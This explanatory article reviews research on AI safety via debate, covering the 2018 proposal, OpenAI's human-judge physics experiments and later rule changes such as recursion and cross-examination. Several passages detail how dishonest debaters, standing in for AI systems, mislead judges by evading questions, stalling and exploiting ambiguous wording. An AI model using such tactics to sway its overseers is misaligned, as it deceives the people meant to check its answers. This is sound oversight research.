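# Debate experiments with human judges, 2019–2022: what OpenAI and NYU tested, and why the results were mostly negative

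## What is a debate experiment with human judges meant to find out?

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two debaters defend rival answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Between 2019 and 2022, two groups tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and the results were mostly negative. The group at OpenAI worked mainly with physics puzzles, after a brief trial of questions about hidden texts. The other group, led from New York University (NYU), used questions about long short stories.

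Debate is meant to solve a problem that is older than AI. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's experiments in the second half of 2019, describes a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist soon has no reason to work hard for a correct answer, because a lazy wrong one that looks convincing earns the same money. Developers train many AI systems in a similar way. People rate what the system produces, and training pushes it towards whatever gets high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. In one case mentioned in *Writeup*, the raters could not, and an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulation learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip they saw.

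### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began from the different amounts of help that a human supervisor can give. A person can show a robotic gripper how to pick up a block. Nobody can show a robot with unfamiliar joints how to do a backflip, but anybody can recognise a backflip and reward it. Harder tasks defeat recognition too, because the answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and then somebody has to point the flaw out. But the critic may be wrong or lying, so the critic needs a critic, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed to turn this regress into a game:

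1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (They may give the same one.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won, under an instruction such as to reward the most useful true statement.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

The debate serves to train the systems. Once training is over, a user can stop at the second step and take the answer.

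Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing the merits of every destination, and a debater who abandons that line (by switching to Hawaii, say) loses. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score when the game is over. If both players are strong, the result of one game is evidence about how the other games they might have played would have ended.

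Debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, and training should settle into a state where both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said this was an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, and did not claim to have proved it.

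They did prove a result about an idealised judge, using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. The result replaces the person with a simple program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one powerful adviser gives it a solution to check, it can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find. With two debaters, Alice offers a statement *x*, Bob offers a reply *y*, and Alice has a winning case if some *x* survives every possible *y*. In symbols, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially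 with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2<sup>20</sup> numbers (about a million). To check her claim directly, the judge would have to test every number. Instead, Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting it from her total gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it in the same way, and after twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract, and test whether that one number is prime.

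However, Bob must know at every split which half is false. The theorem ensures this by assuming unlimited computing power and perfect play, an assumption that later failed in OpenAI's own debates. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and listed ways a person might fall short of *H*. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. They may also lose track of a long exchange, or fail to check a step that contains words they don't understand.

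The paper's one formal experiment involved no people. The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels of each image, using a standard collection called MNIST. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest program won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

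Those gains are hard to interpret because the task changed along with the evidence. The unaided network chose among ten digits, whereas in the debate it only compared the two that the programs had claimed. The liar also had an advantage, since it was credited with its best result across all nine false digits. Irving and colleagues ran another version in which the judge again considered all ten digits and the liar won on any wrong guess. The honest program then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which still beat the network's accuracy on random pixels, but by much less. In both versions the debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, which makes it much easier for the honest side to win than in an argument in words.

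### People in place of AI debaters

In 2018 and 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that researchers need not wait for one, because human debaters could play the parts of the two AI systems. The judge in their proposed system was a person anyway, and they most wanted to find out whether people are good enough at judging. They suspected there might be a threshold of judging ability. Debate would strengthen the reasoning of judges above it but amplify the biases of judges below it, because the winning strategy would be to exploit those biases. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

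Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if laypeople can find rules that reward a human expert, such as a physicist, for giving helpful answers, developers can use similar rules to train an AI system that knows more than they do. If no such rules work on human experts, that is a bad sign for training AI systems with superhuman expertise.

The early trials were informal. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the proposal, describes a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player tended to win, but people find it hard to make up a detailed lie quickly, so the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. Irving and Askell thought this weakness was serious, because a judge could catch a human liar by giving each player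 fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The same method might not work against an AI system that invents details without effort.

They also staged two debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, the layperson judging live picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. The second debate was about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems. The judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it, including several people who only read the transcript, identified the honest expert. Two debates prove very little, but the contrast suggested to Irving and Askell that the rules of a debate matter a great deal.

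Irving and Askell wanted to learn whether the *winning* strategy in debate is honest, but experiments in which humans stand in for AI debaters can show this only if both sides have found their best strategies. People may lie badly because they dislike lying or haven't practiced it, and domain experts in particular may be trained only in telling the truth. If the honest side then wins, the experiment may have measured the liar's incompetence. Practice and selection can reduce this problem, but nobody can rule out a better lie that no participant thought of. Irving and Askell also admitted that it is hard to generalize from human debaters to AI systems that do not yet exist. They worried more about misleading positive results than misleading negative ones, and thought a negative result might be easier to believe because they expected the problem to get harder as AI systems become more capable.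 Even so, a human experiment can also fail because the honest debater argued poorly.

### The parts of an experiment

In the 2018 proposal debaters choose what to argue for, but in the experiments researchers assign the sides. The honest debater gets the correct answer, and the dishonest debater gets a wrong one and is allowed to mislead. Irving and colleagues gave two reasons for assigning sides. First, two people free to choose might both tell the truth out of habit, which would leave nothing to judge. Second, if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a system trained to play as well as possible would end up honest.

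The researchers must know the correct answer to score the judge. This makes every such experiment somewhat artificial, since debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody can look up. The wrong answer must be plausible enough that the judge cannot reject it unaided. Irving and Askell added that the full case for the correct answer should be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise one debater could write out a proof and the opponent would hardly matter. They also said the judge needs some facts to check, because nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. These requirements can conflict, they noted, because a question easy enough to have an undisputed answer is often too easy to debate.

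The judge's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Guessing between two answers scores 50%, but judges don't always start there. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before human judges who were not experts in them. Before reading a debate, the judges were right only 41.3% of the time, because many of them held mistaken beliefs about the topic. Afterward they were right 57.6% of the time, which is only about 8 percentage points better than guessing but 16 points better than where they started.

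A debate experiment's baseline, the condition without debate that researchers use for comparison, determines what the experiment can show. Barnes and colleagues at first planned to use two baselines. The easier one to beat was the judge's answer before seeing any argument. The harder one was the judge's answer after reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct answer or a wrong one. Only the harder baseline can show whether having an opponent adds anything to hearing an argument. Later researchers created a similar baseline called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

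The OpenAI and NYU experiments differ most in the advantage they give debaters over the judge. The simplest advantage to create is an information gap, in which the debaters have read something that the judge has not. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 as a substitute for debaters who think better than the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a later NYU experiment, used science fiction stories that the judges could not read. In 91% of its debates, the judge began close to guessing, with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. Verified quotations from the stories then gave judges facts to rely on.

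An information gap is also easy to close, at least in principle, by giving the judge the story. A skill gap remains even when the judge reads everything the debaters read. For example, Barnes and colleagues asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The judge can't answer without the relevant concepts, and the debaters can't settle the question by quoting a passage. They have to get the judge to follow reasoning in new and confusing terms, and a dishonest debater can exploit the confusion.

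Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that a test based only on hidden text is limited because future AI systems will probably reason better than people about mathematics and logic, as well as having read more. Michael and colleagues concede much the same about the stories they used in their own experiment. OpenAI's team had tried hidden texts in 2019 and moved to physics, partly because they thought debate would have to cope with concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

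## What did OpenAI try first, and why did judges pick wrong answers?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* came out in February 2019, when OpenAI was starting experiments of the kind the paper called for and advertising full-time jobs for social scientists. OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, made up of Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, did most of the work in the second half of that year. Barnes later told the podcaster Daniel Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. People stood in for the AI debaters and played to win, and the team changed the rules whenever the rules failed to favour honesty.

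### Free-text debates

The team first planned a more conventional experiment, in which two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, roughly sixty words, with almost no rules about their content. The team would then show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and statistically compare their verdicts with two baselines, the judge's answer without help and after a single explanation.

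The judges were the first problem. Barnes and colleagues worried that Mechanical Turk workers rush through tasks, and that selecting clever workers did not fix this. If a judge skims the transcript, even a well-argued debate will look useless. The team also suspected that judges needed to talk with the debaters, because someone who only reads a transcript cannot tell them where they stopped following the argument.

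So the team switched to more capable judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This failure was more serious than the trouble with online workers because haste could not explain it.

Filan asked Barnes whether a smarter reader would notice when a debater dodged a valid criticism. She thought the difficulty was more fundamental. If you listen to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand at all, and each claims the other has made a mistake, you can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. Even with an hour to go back over everything they said, you could still lack the physics needed to choose between them. The debaters know which mistake is real, but in a free-text exchange the dishonest one has every reason to keep the conversation away from it.

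### A target of 90%

In the theoretical model of debate, honesty has a built-in advantage because the honest debater points to the flaw in the other side's argument, and the judge decides on that small point alone. Barnes and colleagues were not confident that this advantage existed in practice. They dropped the planned comparisons with baselines and set a target that debates would reach only if the advantage existed. Judges had to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide, and researchers and participants had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The team could check this target much faster than it could run a statistical comparison, although debates can fall short of 90% and still help judges.

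From then on, the team tested its rules mostly in debates among its own members. When debates failed, it tried to state the problem precisely, changed the rules to address it, and ran more. If the debates had started to work, the team would next have tried to break them with harder questions or a bounty for anyone who could beat them. It hoped to find either rules that held up against the most devious liars or a clear account of a problem that made debate impossible for some class of questions, but it had neither at the end of 2019.

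The evidence from this work is qualitative. Barnes and colleagues describe how debates went wrong and reproduce excerpts, but give no table of judge accuracy. *Debate update* (December 2020), the team's second report, by Barnes and Christiano, has none either. It links to further documents, but readers reported that they could not open some of them. The target was 90%, so "didn't work reliably" could mean that judges were right half the time or 85% of the time. In at least one debate, Barnes argued both sides herself. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses in the rules, but it cannot show how often a liar would beat an independent opponent, or whether the judges would have done worse without a debate.

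### Choosing the judges

The team went back to online judges in 2020. By August it had a procedure for selecting good judges on Mechanical Turk, who got five minutes to judge the final round of a debate. That month, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people to play the dishonest debater. She wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. She also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. A year after the first free-text debates, the plan was to begin with a small pilot, which she expected to reveal flaws in the experiment's rules.

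Barnes and Christiano report that judges recruited through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, made poor judgments, at least partly because they paid too little attention or reasoned badly. The team wrote a short screening test with five questions on attention and critical reasoning, plus a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate puzzles. Candidates had to get all five reasoning questions right and at least one physics question *wrong*.

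The researchers turn away people who do well at physics because a judge who already understands the subject may pick the right answer without any help from the debate. They then learn nothing from the success. The reasoning questions screen out careless judges. If such a judge picks the wrong answer after the honest debater has plainly exposed the lie, the researchers cannot blame the debate. The two requirements select people who can follow an argument but probably can't solve the puzzle alone.

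The filter is rough, since someone who knows a lot of physics can get one easy question wrong. It also selects judges who reason more carefully than most people, and rules that work for them might not work for others.

### From hidden texts to physics puzzles

Before settling on physics, the team tried debates about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in limited quotations. Barnes and colleagues mention this trial in passing and give no results, so nothing suggests that they dropped it because it failed. They preferred the short, tricky problems in L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*, partly because the judge would be unfamiliar with the concepts. The problems range from mechanics to relativity and require a careful grasp of the concepts but little calculation.

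The team had six criteria for a good question. Smart, attentive judges should often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right. The experimenters should understand it well enough to follow which claims in a debate are true. Barnes and colleagues admit that a question hard enough for the judges may also be hard for the experimenters, but the experimenters can take time to study the answer. No simple argument should settle the question at once, because the team was more interested in problems that require combining several strands of reasoning. The question should also need little formal mathematics, because the team was already fairly confident that debate would work for mathematics and wanted to study less exact kinds of reasoning.

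The last two criteria caused trouble in practice. One was that debaters should know the answer because they understand the problem, not merely because they have seen what happens. The team tried a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, which behave in a counterintuitive way that videos clearly show. Neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. A debater who can only report the observation gives the judge no reasoning to examine.

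The other requirement was that anyone who understands the problem should see that exactly one answer is right. Several promising questions failed this test. While building the case for the wrong answer, the researchers noticed that the question was ambiguous and the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano still found that debaters were sometimes unsure how to interpret a puzzle. They added a "question-definer", a person with no more knowledge of physics than a judge, who told the debaters what the wording meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

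Barnes and colleagues mainly looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Easy questions on which debate fails help to isolate a fault, just as the simplest input that crashes a program helps an engineer find the bug. But because the questions were selected for failure, nobody can use them to estimate how well debate would work on ordinary questions.

### The melting iceberg

One of the team's favorite puzzles was about a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside. *Icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, a physics forum post by neorich, describes a longer version from *Thinking Physics*. Three baths are full to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one contains a bubble of unfrozen water, and one contains a railway spike. What happens to the water level in each bath when the ice melts? According to the book, it stays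 the same in the first two baths and goes down in the third.

A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so a 10-kilogram iceberg displaces 10 kilograms of water, which is 10 litres. The ice itself takes up almost 11 litres, because water expands when it freezes, and the extra volume sticks out above the surface. When the ice melts, it turns back into 10 litres of water. Walorski, in *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted*, suggests imagining lifting the ice out and leaving a hole in the water where it had floated. The meltwater would fill that hole exactly, so the water level does not change.

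An air bubble makes the iceberg bulkier but adds almost no weight, so the iceberg floats higher but still displaces 10 litres and melts into 10 litres. A bubble of unfrozen water adds weight, but when the ice melts, it adds to the bath exactly as much water as it had displaced. The spike makes the level fall. If it weighs 400 grams, it makes the floating iceberg displace an extra 400 millilitres, but once the ice has melted and the spike lies on the bottom, it displaces only its own volume, about 50 millilitres.

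Even easier versions confuse people. A quiz in the University of Illinois' *Physics 101* included a question about a plain ice cube in a full glass. The most popular of the three answers drew only 55% of the responses, so at least 45% were wrong. A physics blog at the University of Waikato describes an exam question about an ice cube with a coin inside. After the exam, a group argued about it until they worked out that the water level falls.

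The forum post also shows how good a wrong answer can sound. Neorich understood why the level stays the same with the water bubble and falls with the spike, but believed that it should also fall with the air bubble. Neorich reasoned carefully from the fact that air has weight, arguing that the iceberg must displace a little extra water to carry the air inside it. When the ice melts, the argument went, the air floats away and adds nothing to the bath.

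The surrounding air also holds the iceberg up slightly, which neorich left out. The bubble increases the iceberg's volume above the water by exactly the bubble's own volume. If the air inside is at the same pressure and temperature as the air outside, the extra lift cancels the weight of the air inside. A dishonest debater could make neorich's argument in two sentences, and the honest debater would then have 350 characters to explain buoyancy in air to a judge who is still unsure about buoyancy in water.

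### How the dishonest debaters got away

Debate works only if the honest debater can press on the weak part of a false argument until the judge sees that it is wrong. In the free-text debates, this often did not happen. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or call it too vague to answer, and the judge had to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes and colleagues say that the debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point instead of narrowing their disagreement.

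In one debate about the icebergs, the honest debater had just agreed with the opponent on an earlier point, then asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The question was promising because a pocket of air is just a region where the density is close to zero, so an opponent who admits that uneven density makes no difference has nearly admitted that the bubble makes none.

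The dishonest debater didn't want to answer and played for time by asking what "the density varying" meant. Did the overall density stay constant? Then came a new question for the honest debater: why was the answer the same for icebergs "A" and "W", when their densities were different? (The letters presumably stand for the icebergs with air and water inside.)

None of this looks dishonest, because people who argue in good faith also ask for clarification, and someone who thinks density is what matters could fairly ask about A and W. But the honest debater now has to clarify the original question and also explain why the water level depends on weight and not on density. Doing both may leave no space to repeat the question the opponent avoided, while insisting on an answer first may make the honest debater look like the one who is dodging. Either way, the discussion has moved from the dishonest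 debater's argument to the honest debater's consistency, and a judge who doesn't know the physics can't easily see that only one side is stalling.

When a debater evades a question, an alert judge can find the unanswered question in the transcript. Barnes and colleagues describe another tactic that leaves no such trace, in which the dishonest debater breaks the problem down in the wrong way and then makes claims that are each true but lead to the wrong answer within that framework.

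One argument from the physics debates shows how this can happen, though Barnes and colleagues discuss it mainly as a case of ambiguous wording, a problem they later tried to fix with cross-examination. The debater argued that once the air escapes from the bubble, the iceberg floats lower and displaces more than before, which makes the bath overflow. Suppose the 10-kilogram iceberg has a two-litre bubble below the waterline. It displaces 10 litres, made up of 8 litres of ice and 2 litres of air. When the ice around the bubble melts through, the air escapes, water fills the hole, and the iceberg sinks until 10 litres of ice are under water. The debater is right that the iceberg floats lower and that the ice displaces more than before, 10 litres instead of 8. But the ice and air together displaced 10 litres at the start, so the water level has not changed.

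The honest debater has no obvious false statement to attack, because the iceberg does sink lower and the ice does displace more water. The error is to consider only the ice, when the water level depends on the ice and the air together. To show this, the honest debater has to explain how the steps of the argument fit together, which takes more words than a flat denial and requires the judge to keep the whole argument in mind. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out the shift in meaning might work sometimes but did not seem to work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are relatively easy to understand.

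Who framed the discussion therefore mattered. The debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater had to attack a compelling case made by the dishonest debater than when the honest debater built their own. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater who framed the discussion could compare the weight of the ice with the weight of the meltwater and never mention the moment when the air escapes.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised the related concern that attacking an argument and defending one are not equally easy, as is well known in policy debate, a competitive form of debating at American schools and universities. The team also worried that speaking first or last could give a debater an advantage. Such advantages help whichever debater has them, honest or not. The team's next set of rules therefore required both debaters to present their own cases at the same time and let each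 attack the other's.

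## How did OpenAI change the rules, and what did each change fix?

The first new rules were meant to stop evasion. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could ignore an objection and hope the judge forgot it. Barnes and colleagues considered formal styles of argument and ways to make debaters commit to claims in advance. By the end of 2019, they had settled on a format in which each round narrows the disagreement and the judge rules only on the last and smallest point.

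### Rounds and recursion

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. They then go through four steps:

1. Each debater writes an argument of two to four supporting claims, without seeing what the other is writing. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, must fit into 250 characters, or about forty words.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and in 250 characters. An objection can attack one claim or the way the claims fit together.
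3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection the opponent has raised. A debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument. A debater who challenges one agrees to stake the whole debate on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the entire subject of the next round, a step called recursion.

The debate ends when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or when no challenged objection is left. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins that round wins the debate. The judge may read the earlier rounds, but only to understand the last one.

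Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine. To support this, the dishonest debater has to break down the count, and claims that there are five primes up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. The second number is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first, saying that there are only four primes up to 10. The dishonest debater challenges the objection, and the second round is about the numbers up to 10.

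The dishonest debater now has to split the five primes in the same way, and claims that two of them are between 5 and 10. The honest debater replies that there is only one. In the third round, the judge only has to find the primes between 5 and 10, instead of counting all the primes up to 20.

Under these rules, a dishonest debater must either concede an objection or dispute it. Changing the subject doesn't help, because the next round covers only one subject. The short limit also stops debaters from hiding a weak claim in a long speech. Debaters can save space by numbering a piece of text and referring to it later, so a physics argument might read "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)".

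The team had no settled way to choose which challenged objection to pursue, so it let the dishonest debater choose. This was deliberately harsh, because the outcome of the debate could then depend on one poor objection from the honest debater.

OpenAI also gave judges instructions for interpreting the result, including to assume that exactly one debater was completely honest. Under that assumption, anything both debaters agreed on was true, and clear evidence that one had lied meant the other should win. Barnes and colleagues thought a layperson would find it much easier to spot a lie than to weigh two whole arguments. The assumption would sometimes be false for AI debaters, but Barnes and colleagues argued that, in theory, honesty would still be the best strategy if judges who made the assumption preferred the honest debater to every kind of liar more than half the time.

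However, a system has to learn that strategy, and early in training both debaters may be dishonest. If judges reward only complete honesty, a debater gains nothing by lying a little less. One reader of the 2019 report suggested that the judge would probably catch the more blatant liar first, which would give debaters a reason to improve. The reader also said that a debater about to lose a point will start arguing that it is irrelevant.

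If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was also instructed to assume that each conceded objection was probably valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this assumption was wrong, because debaters concede for tactical reasons. For example, an honest debater might have an 80% chance of defeating an objection but an 85% chance of winning the debate if they concede it. They should then concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

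Barnes and Christiano later listed the structured format as the solution to evasion. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said the team thought it had simply fixed the problem of debates not focusing on the right point. She gave no figures, and the team was assessing rules it had designed and debates it had run.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The new format made ambiguity a bigger problem. A debater limited to forty words can't define unfamiliar terms, and recursion separates a claim from the argument that explains it. Barnes and colleagues found that seemingly simple phrases in the physics debates often had several reasonable meanings, and that the outcome could depend on which one the judge had in mind.

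In the debate about the floating iceberg with an air bubble, one such phrase was "the iceberg's displacement". The dishonest debater argued in two steps:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases.
2. If its displacement increases, the water spills over.

The first step is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But the second step is about the water pushed aside by the ice and air together, and that amount doesn't change. If challenged, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice in the first step, or the ice and air in the second, so each step looks sound to a judge who sees it alone.

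Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because the honest debater has the same forty-word limit and will be ambiguous too. Asking the dishonest debater what the phrase means also helps little once the next round has begun, because by then they know which step is under attack and can choose the meaning that protects it.

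Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This was hopeless, because nobody can prepare an answer to everything a hostile opponent might ask. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who seems to have mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater who doesn't know what happened later.

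Cross-examination uses an imagined copy of a debater, saved at the moment he or she finishes writing a statement. At any later point, the opponent can ask that copy a question and get an answer, each up to 200 characters long. The opponent can put the same question to perhaps ten fresh copies and choose which answer to show the judge in place of an argument. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes it.

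In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater plans to attack. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second step, because more displacement by the ice does not mean more displacement in total. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first step, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower in the water.

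The dishonest debater could try to keep both meanings open by having the copies answer at random. But if both answers are equally likely, ten copies will all agree only 1 time in 512, so the honest debater can almost always find two that contradict each other and show them to the judge.

The prime debate works the same way. Before objecting to the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10, the honest debater asks whether "between" includes 5. The dishonest debater replies that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. Only 7 is prime in that range, so the claim is false. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the claim would be true, but 5 would be counted twice, once here and once among the primes up to 5. The honest debater could then object that the two halves don't contain five different primes.

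A copy can also refuse to give a clear answer, for instance by calling the question badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could rephrase the question and eventually quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. They also argued that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. They called part of their argument "hand-wavy" and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

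The OpenAI team justified cross-examination partly on practical grounds, writing that it seemed to help and looked promising in several examples. Barnes later said it was the rule she was most pleased with. She also listed ambiguity among the problems the team thought they had fixed.

### The claimed gain from PSPACE to NEXP

The team also had a theoretical reason to like cross-examination. The 2018 proof covered every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner of any debate by trying every possible exchange in turn. This takes only about as much memory as one transcript, which must be fairly short for the judge to read it.

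Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). NEXP contains the problems where a correct "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check. It includes everything in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose the debaters disagree about what is in a computer's memory after a program has run for 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about a trillion. If the memory is small enough to write down, the dishonest debater has to state what it contained halfway through the run. The debaters can then keep halving the dispute, as in the 2018 example of counting primes, and after forty splits they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

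If the memory is too large to fit in the transcript, the dishonest debater can only describe the halfway state vaguely, so many exact states fit the description. The honest debater can still handle this at the first split, because only one state follows from the start, and it differs in at least one bit from any state that would lead to the false ending. The honest debater asks about that bit and learns which half to attack. After a second split, however, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Each half might then be correct under some reading, even though no reading makes both correct, and there can be exponentially many readings to rule out.

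With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start of the debate, for any bit of the computation's memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half of the computation the debate has moved into, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. If the copies usually give the same answer for each bit, the honest debater can proceed as though the dishonest debater had written out the whole computation in advance, and can trace the mistake to one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits, the honest debater can show the judge an earlier copy's answer.

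Like the 2018 proof, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a problem with the original proposal: the honest strategy may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Barnes told Filan that no one can expect real AI systems to solve arbitrary problems in NEXP. The hope was that they would have shortcuts for some problems that people could solve only with exponentially long methods. The step from PSPACE to NEXP is therefore a reason to think that cross-examination addresses the right weakness in debate, but it doesn't show how often a human judge will pick the right answer.

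The proof also relies on the honest debater knowing how the dishonest debater's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues pictured the debaters as two copies of the same AI model. A reader objected that two copies given different tasks may spend their time on different things. If you and a copy of yourself are racing to solve different puzzles, you won't know how the other puzzle is going. In answer to this problem, Barnes explained to Filan that the two debaters would also share activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it works on an input. One debater would then have access to much of what the other was thinking.

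This closeness might cause problems in training. A dishonest debater wants all its copies to give the same answer, but one that the opponent can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, in which all four players are copies of one person. Teammates must choose the same move or lose, and they can't communicate secretly. Your opponents can predict your move by the same reasoning your teammate uses. The researchers suspected that the game has no equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy, so training might never settle down.

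### Doing without copies of people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed rules with a similar effect for human debaters, such as good-faith backtracking. When a debater's answer to a cross-examination question surprises the opponent, both debaters go back to the round the question was about. The debater who answered confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. For example, if the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, the honest debater can go back and attack the second step instead of the first.

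Once the debaters reach the end without backtracking, each must have been able to predict all the answers they wanted to use, which is roughly what the saved copies were supposed to achieve. But a debater who expects to lose could backtrack forever, and even a game played in good faith could in principle take exponentially long. So the debaters have to explain their intentions to each other and promise not to abuse the rule. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the experiment tested whether debate works once cross-examination is in place, and AI debaters would not need the promise.

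The other substitute used teams of two and required less trust. Debaters A and B had partners, A* and B*, who left the room during the debate. As A and B debated, they wrote notes, hidden from the judge, about what they meant. If A suspected B of changing the meaning of an earlier statement, A could issue a challenge. B* then came back, read the debate and notes only up to that statement, and answered the same question as B. Next, A* read the entire debate and both answers, and guessed which answer came from B*. If A* guessed correctly, A's team won the whole debate.

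B* doesn't know what happened later, so it can't twist the answer to fit. If B has been twisting it, the two answers should differ, and A* should be able to tell which one suits B's current needs. If B has been consistent and left clear notes, A* can only guess.

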